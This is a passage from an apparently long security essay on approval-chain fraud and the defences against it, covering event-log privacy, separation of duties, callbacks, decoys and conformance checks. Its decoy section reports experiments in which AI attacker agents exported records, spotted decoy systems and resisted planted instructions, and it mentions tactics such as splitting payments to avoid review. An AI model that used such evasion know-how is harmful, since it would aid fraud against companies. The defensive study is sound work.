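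Such a trial would need roughly 150 attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 0.8% and 7.2%, at the usual 5% significance level. It would need about 1,850 in each group if attempts succeeded 7.2% of the time with the human map and 5% with the AI map. Few companies would let testers try to deceive their staff that often, so the trial would have to cover many companies with different controls.

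Criminals' own records might be easier to get. Police who seized the servers of a mailbox-theft service could see how many stolen mailboxes led to a payment request, how long that took and how large the victims were. If easier mapping of approval chains matters, the share of stolen mailboxes that lead to a payment request should rise after a service adds AI analysis, and the added victims should mostly be small. If other work is the bottleneck, that share should hardly change, and the amount of fraud should depend mainly on the supply of bank accounts that can receive the money.

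## Limiting what can be inferred, and controls that hold when known

A company can make its workflows harder to reconstruct, and it can choose controls that still work against someone who has reconstructed them. It probably needs both, because an attacker with a staff account can learn the workflows that staff have to know, and even controls designed to work against an informed attacker sometimes fail.

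### What to publish and who can read the rest

A company has to tell suppliers on its website where to send invoices, but it doesn't have to say who approves them or the amount above which a director must sign. Removing names inconveniences honest visitors, and job titles tend to become public anyway. A company does better to protect its approval limits, because public sources rarely contain them.

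Inside the company, the usual advice is *least privilege*, which means giving each person and program only the access their work requires. Purchasing staff need the purchasing policy, but few of them need the whole event log or the finance team's mail. If access is narrower, an attacker who steals one account can reconstruct only part of the company's workflows and approval chains, and a language model may fill in the missing parts wrongly.

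An AI assistant connected to company records should have no wider access than the person using it, but its reading speed is still a problem. One remedy is a "prescript", Saltzer and Schroeder's term in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) for a rule that someone must follow before getting access. The rule gives a person the chance to judge whether the access is necessary. For example, an assistant could summarise one ticket freely but need a colleague's agreement before going through a thousand. I have found no test of this with AI assistants.

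Companies can also limit how many requests a customer or account may make. This works better for complicated workflows than for simple rules. Learning a whole hidden system can take hundreds of queries, but each yes-or-no answer about an amount can halve the remaining range, so eight consistent answers would narrow a limit between 0 and 20,000 to within 100. Someone with several accounts gets several allowances, so the company has to look for similar requests across accounts.

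### Finding one case in an event log

Companies share event logs with consultants, software vendors and researchers, usually after removing names. A case may still be recognisable from its steps and dates. For example, a supplier knows when it received an order and when it was paid. If only one case in the log matches those dates, the supplier can identify it and read the rest of its record, including how many approvals it needed.

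Nuñez von Voigt, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Re-identification Risk of Event Logs for Process Mining*, measured how often this could happen in 12 public logs about real people. They picked some recorded steps from each case at random and counted the cases that no other case matched:

$$U = \frac{\text{cases that are the only match for their known steps}}{\text{all cases}}$$

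In 11 of the 12 logs, more than 62% of cases were unique. The other log recorded dates but not times, and had few kinds of activity.

They give more detail for a Dutch hospital's log of 1,049 patients with suspected sepsis.

| What the observer knows about a patient | Unique cases |
|---|---|
| Four steps with exact times | 100% |
| Four steps with dates only | 31% |
| All steps with dates only | 70% |
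| All steps, departments and age group, no times | about 37% |
| All steps and age group, no times | at most 9% |

Removing times and departments therefore helps a great deal. The hospital had also shifted the times before publication, so the figures for exact times and dates apply only to an observer who knows the shifted ones. Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues deliberately didn't try to identify anyone, and a unique case is a risk only if somebody already knows enough about it to recognise it.

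Publishing a diagram instead of the log doesn't remove the risk. *Privacy-Preserving Directly-Follows Graphs* (Elkoumy, Pankova and Dumas, 2020) gives an example in which only one patient went straight from one treatment to another. Anyone who knew the patient had done this could read the time between the two treatments off the published graph. *Control-flow Reconstruction Attacks on Business Process Models* (Kirchmann, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) warns that process models labelled with frequencies may let outsiders reconstruct how the original cases ran.

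### k-anonymity: merging similar cases

Under *k-anonymity*, every case in the released log must look the same as at least *k* − 1 others. *A Distance Measure for Privacy-preserving Process Mining based on Feature Learning* (2021) describes PRETSA, a method that does this for sequences. It finds opening sequences that too few cases share and merges those cases into a similar, more common route. An observer then has at most a 1 in *k* chance of linking a released case to the right person.

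Of the ten purchases described earlier, three had finance approval and seven did not. If the released log contains only the order of steps, the company can meet *k* = 3 without changing anything. To meet *k* = 5, it has to merge the three purchases into the other seven, which removes finance approval from the log.

Both an outsider and the company's own consultant would then miss the approval that matters most for large purchases. If the log still contained amounts, the consultant might report that three large purchases had skipped finance.

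The loss can be much greater in a real log. Elkoumy and colleagues report that another k-anonymity method, at a strong privacy setting, left only 13% of the activities in the hospital log, about two of its 16. They add that once a step is removed, an arrow no longer means that one activity directly followed another, so users can draw wrong conclusions about whether staff followed the rules.

### Differential privacy: adding noise

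*Differential privacy* makes the released result almost equally likely whether or not any one case is in the log. Let *L*₁ and *L*₂ be logs that differ by one case, *M* the randomised release method and *S* any set of possible results. Then

$$\Pr[M(L_1) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \times \Pr[M(L_2) \in S]$$

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Including a case can make a result at most about 11% more likely at ε = 0.1, and at most about 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1.

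A common method adds random noise to each count. In the ten purchases, manager approval led directly to finance approval three times. One purchase can change that count by at most one, so the noise must have an average size of 1/ε. At ε = 1, the released count would typically be off by one. At ε = 0.1, it would typically be off by ten, which would make a count of three meaningless.

The method also adds noise to the counts of arrows that never occurred, because their absence could reveal information. Five activities allow 25 arrows, and only five of them occurred in the ten purchases. With noise of average size 1, about six of the other 20 would round to a count of at least one, so the released graph would have more false arrows than true ones.

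Lim, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Event Data Partitioning on Privacy-aware Process Discovery*, found this kind of damage in three real logs of loan and permit applications. Adding noise to the directly-follows counts reduced precision to below 0.2, so the process models allowed far more behaviour than had occurred. Splitting each log into sub-processes before adding noise raised precision to as much as 0.6, though it usually lowered fitness.

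Methods that release whole routes have other faults. Wangelik, Rafiei and colleagues (2025), in *Releasing Differentially Private Event Logs Using Generative Models*, explain that older methods invent routes and remove common real ones. The Libra method discards rare routes, and at strict settings it returned an empty log for the hospital, whose cases took 846 different routes. Wangelik and colleagues instead train a generator on the log, adding noise during training, and release the artificial cases it produces.

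*Differentially Private Release of Event Logs for Process Mining* (2022) addresses the supplier's position more directly. Its method limits how much an attacker who knows the start of a case can improve a guess about the rest. Because the method samples existing cases, it adds no new routes through the process.

Elkoumy and colleagues point out that the risks of separate releases add up, so repeated answers weaken the protection. If a company answered the same question a hundred times at ε = 0.1, with fresh noise each time, the average of the answers would typically be off by about one. The company therefore needs to limit the total number of answers as well as add noise to each.

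A more basic limitation of differential privacy against reconnaissance is that it protects individual cases rather than the process. If 3,000 of a large company's 10,000 purchases went to finance for approval, an error of ten in that count would not hide the approval step. Researchers in this field count an accurate process model as a success, but an attacker wants that accuracy too. *Privacy and Confidentiality in Process Mining* (Elkoumy, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues, 2021) treats keeping company secrets as a reason for protection separate from privacy rules.

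To hide an approval chain, a company would have to remove the approvers' names and amounts, and perhaps replace the step labels with codes. Codes would hide the step names from a language model, but someone who knows how purchasing usually works may still guess them from the diagram's shape.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a small secret that the users can change easily. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* traces the same idea through Claude Shannon's maxim, "The enemy knows the system", to Paul Baran, who argued in 1964 that secure systems in general should have unclassified designs.

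A good test of a human procedure under this principle is whether the control would still work if an attacker had the purchasing manual. Someone who approves requests because they look normal is relying partly on the attacker not knowing what normal looks like, whereas a payment system that requires the approver's security key doesn't depend on the attacker's ignorance.

The analogy with ciphers is weaker in other ways. People outside an organisation can study a published cipher for years and report its faults, but hardly anyone would do that for a company's purchasing manual. Publishing the manual would therefore bring little benefit and save attackers some work. A cipher also behaves the same way every time, while an approver may be tired or afraid to question the chief executive, and a map of the approval chain can help an attacker find that person. Kerckhoffs's principle is a reason to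 design controls that still work if the manual leaks, but it doesn't justify publishing the manual.

Random checks are one human procedure with something like a cryptographic key, because knowing the rule doesn't reveal which items will be picked. Suppose finance reviews every purchase over 10,000 and a tenth of the smaller ones, chosen at random. If an attacker splits one large payment into five small ones, there is a 41% chance that finance will review at least one of them.

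### Two people and a number already on file

*Separation of duties* divides a task so that nobody can complete it alone. Cryptosmith illustrates this with a drawer for launch codes that has two separate padlocks. In an organisation, one employee might add a supplier's bank details and another release the payment. Learning both employees' names doesn't give an attacker control of both accounts.

The benefit of requiring two approvers depends on how separate they are. If an attacker has a 5% chance of taking over each account, and the chances are independent, the chance of getting both is 0.25%. If one administrator can reset both passwords, taking over that administrator's account is enough. Two approvers who rely on the same AI assistant to check invoices may also make the same mistake.

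Independent confirmation means checking a request using contact details the company had before the request arrived. When a supplier sends new bank details, an employee calls the number already on file, not the one in the email. Knowing about the call doesn't let an attacker answer the supplier's phone, so the earlier calculation treated this control as equally effective whether or not the attacker had the map.

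A call to the number on file to confirm new bank details fails if the attacker has already changed that number, so the company should confirm any new number through the old one. The call also fails if an employee skips it because the payment is urgent, or if the person who answers is working with the attacker. A map of the company's workflow might reveal who tends to skip the call. The control works against an attacker who knows about it only if staff make the call, which is a reason to have the payment software block new bank details until somebody has recorded it.

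### Noticing someone who is making a map

An intruder who is mapping a company tends to read widely. They may use an employee's account to open policies from several departments, search for many colleagues or try systems the employee never uses. An outsider may submit a series of refund requests that differ only in the amount. New employees, auditors and AI assistants do similar things.

That makes ordinary alarms unreliable. Suppose one of 1,001 accounts belongs to an intruder, and each week an alarm has a 90% chance of flagging the intruder but also flags 1% of honest users. It would raise about ten false alarms a week, and only about 8% of its warnings would be correct.

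A decoy, such as a fake account or document, should do better because nobody has an honest reason to use it. Several studies from 2026 tested whether AI agents fall for decoys.

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) had a small language model try to export protected records from a mock service, with 20 attempts under each of three conditions.

| Condition | Records exported | Attacker identified and blocked |
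|---|---|---|
| Real key exposed | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Exposure fixed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Fake key in its place | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The prevention came entirely from fixing the weakness, while the decoy showed who was attacking. The decoy's placement also mattered. In an earlier trial, which ran one session for each of two kinds of defence, another small model ignored decoys placed beside a real exposed key and targeted the key directly.

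In a further trial, a legitimate AI agent had the correct key but used the fake one and lost its access. So once a company uses AI agents itself, a decoy alarm is no longer near-certain evidence of an attack. Ghifiardi suggests reversible responses, such as a 15-minute block. These results all come from one independent researcher, who tested a single mock service and models far smaller than the leading ones.

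In other results, how well decoys work depends on what the attacker expects. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites AgentSnare, which lures agents into a simulated machine. AgentSnare's developers reported no real break-ins on 15 test tasks, each attempted three times. But Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, found that AI agents correctly identified 97% of decoy systems when they knew the typical signs, compared with 19% when they didn't. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) also notes that attacking agents can recognise and avoid decoys, and that developers increasingly train models to resist the hidden instructions that many earlier traps relied on.

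Decoys may still be useful against attackers who know about them. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study of 130 professional security testers in which those who had heard that decoys might be present made less progress, even though they couldn't reliably identify them. It is unclear whether doubt slows an AI agent in the same way.

These tests used decoy machines and keys. A decoy for approval chains might be a fictitious finance approver, and any payment request sent to that person would raise an alarm. This approach appears to be untested. The decoy could backfire if the company's own AI assistant read it and told an employee to get the fictitious person's approval.

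### Using the same methods to check email

Defenders can collect public information about a message much as attackers collect it about a target. Stavrakas, Crichigno and Hikmet built such a system at the University of South Carolina, described in *A Defensive Mirroring Framework for Explainable Detection of AI-Enabled Spear Phishing*. The system extracts links, sender details and other technical signs from an email and looks them up in public databases. A language model identifies persuasion tactics, such as urgency or false authority, then combines all the findings into a verdict and a short explanation.

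The researchers recruited people through a directory of non-profit organisations and asked them to sort real phishing and legitimate emails from a large university. One group had no help, another saw the results of the lookups, and the rest saw the AI's verdict and explanation.

| Help given | People | Correct overall | Phishing caught | Legitimate emails wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | about 51% | 50.3% | 49.7% |
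| Lookup results | 70 | about 77% | 73.7% | 20.3% |
| AI verdict and explanation | 67 | about 98% | 99.1% | 2.9% |

Without help, the recruits did no better than chance. They may have found the task unusually hard because they were judging another organisation's mail and couldn't know what was normal there. The 98% also partly reflects the AI's own accuracy, since anyone who copied its verdicts would have matched its score.

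The test used equal numbers of phishing and legitimate emails. If one email in a thousand were phishing, the same error rates would produce about 29 false warnings for each real one. Lookups would also help less with a fraudulent invoice sent from a supplier's genuine account. Catching that would require information about how the supplier normally bills and who normally approves its invoices, and the company has much fuller records of this than most attackers do.

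### How auditors find skipped approvals

Auditors can use those records to check whether staff follow the rules. In *conformance checking*, a program compares each recorded case with the prescribed process and lists the differences. Suppose finance must approve any purchase over 10,000 before the order goes out, and nobody may approve their own request. The program selects the large purchases, sorts the steps of each by time and looks for a finance approval before the order. It then compares the account that made the request with the one that approved it.

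The program would find missing approvals, approvals added after the order, and approvals by the person who made the request. An auditor still has to ask what happened, because the controller may have agreed by phone or the software may have failed to record the step. The program also can't tell a careful approval from an automatic one, although a manager who approves forty purchases in two minutes probably didn't read them.

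A list of skipped controls would be more useful to a thief than the purchasing manual, so the company should restrict access to the list at least as tightly as access to the log. *A Privacy-Preserving Approach to Conformance Checking* (2026) is one attempt to combine conformance checks with privacy protection.

### Would a strange procedure be safer?

Since language models tend to expect the textbook process, a company might protect itself by putting the steps in an unusual order or requiring a form that no other company uses. Kourani and colleagues' experiment gives this idea some support, since an attacker who trusted a model's textbook version of the process might send a request that staff would find odd.

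This protection is fragile, however. A strict prompt halved the number of textbook answers in that experiment. An attacker with a stolen mailbox can also copy the last genuine request, including its unusual form, without understanding the procedure.

An unusual workflow makes daily work harder for staff. New employees take longer to learn it, suppliers get it wrong, and the company's own AI tools may give textbook advice that doesn't apply. If honest requests often contain mistakes, a mistake in a fraudulent one is less likely to attract attention.

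Suppose an odd procedure halves the success rate of informed frauds from 7.2% to 3.6%. For a company that faces ten such attempts a year, at the FBI's average loss of $123,000, this saves about $44,000. If the procedure adds five minutes to each of 10,000 purchases, at $40 an hour, it costs about $33,000. A leak halfway through the year would cut the saving to $22,000 but leave the cost unchanged. (Apart from the average loss, these figures are invented, and ten informed attempts a year is probably far too many for most companies.)

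A company that relies on a secret should choose one it can replace in an afternoon, such as a code agreed with each supplier by phone. The company would have to keep the code out of email, where an attacker who had broken into a mailbox could read it.
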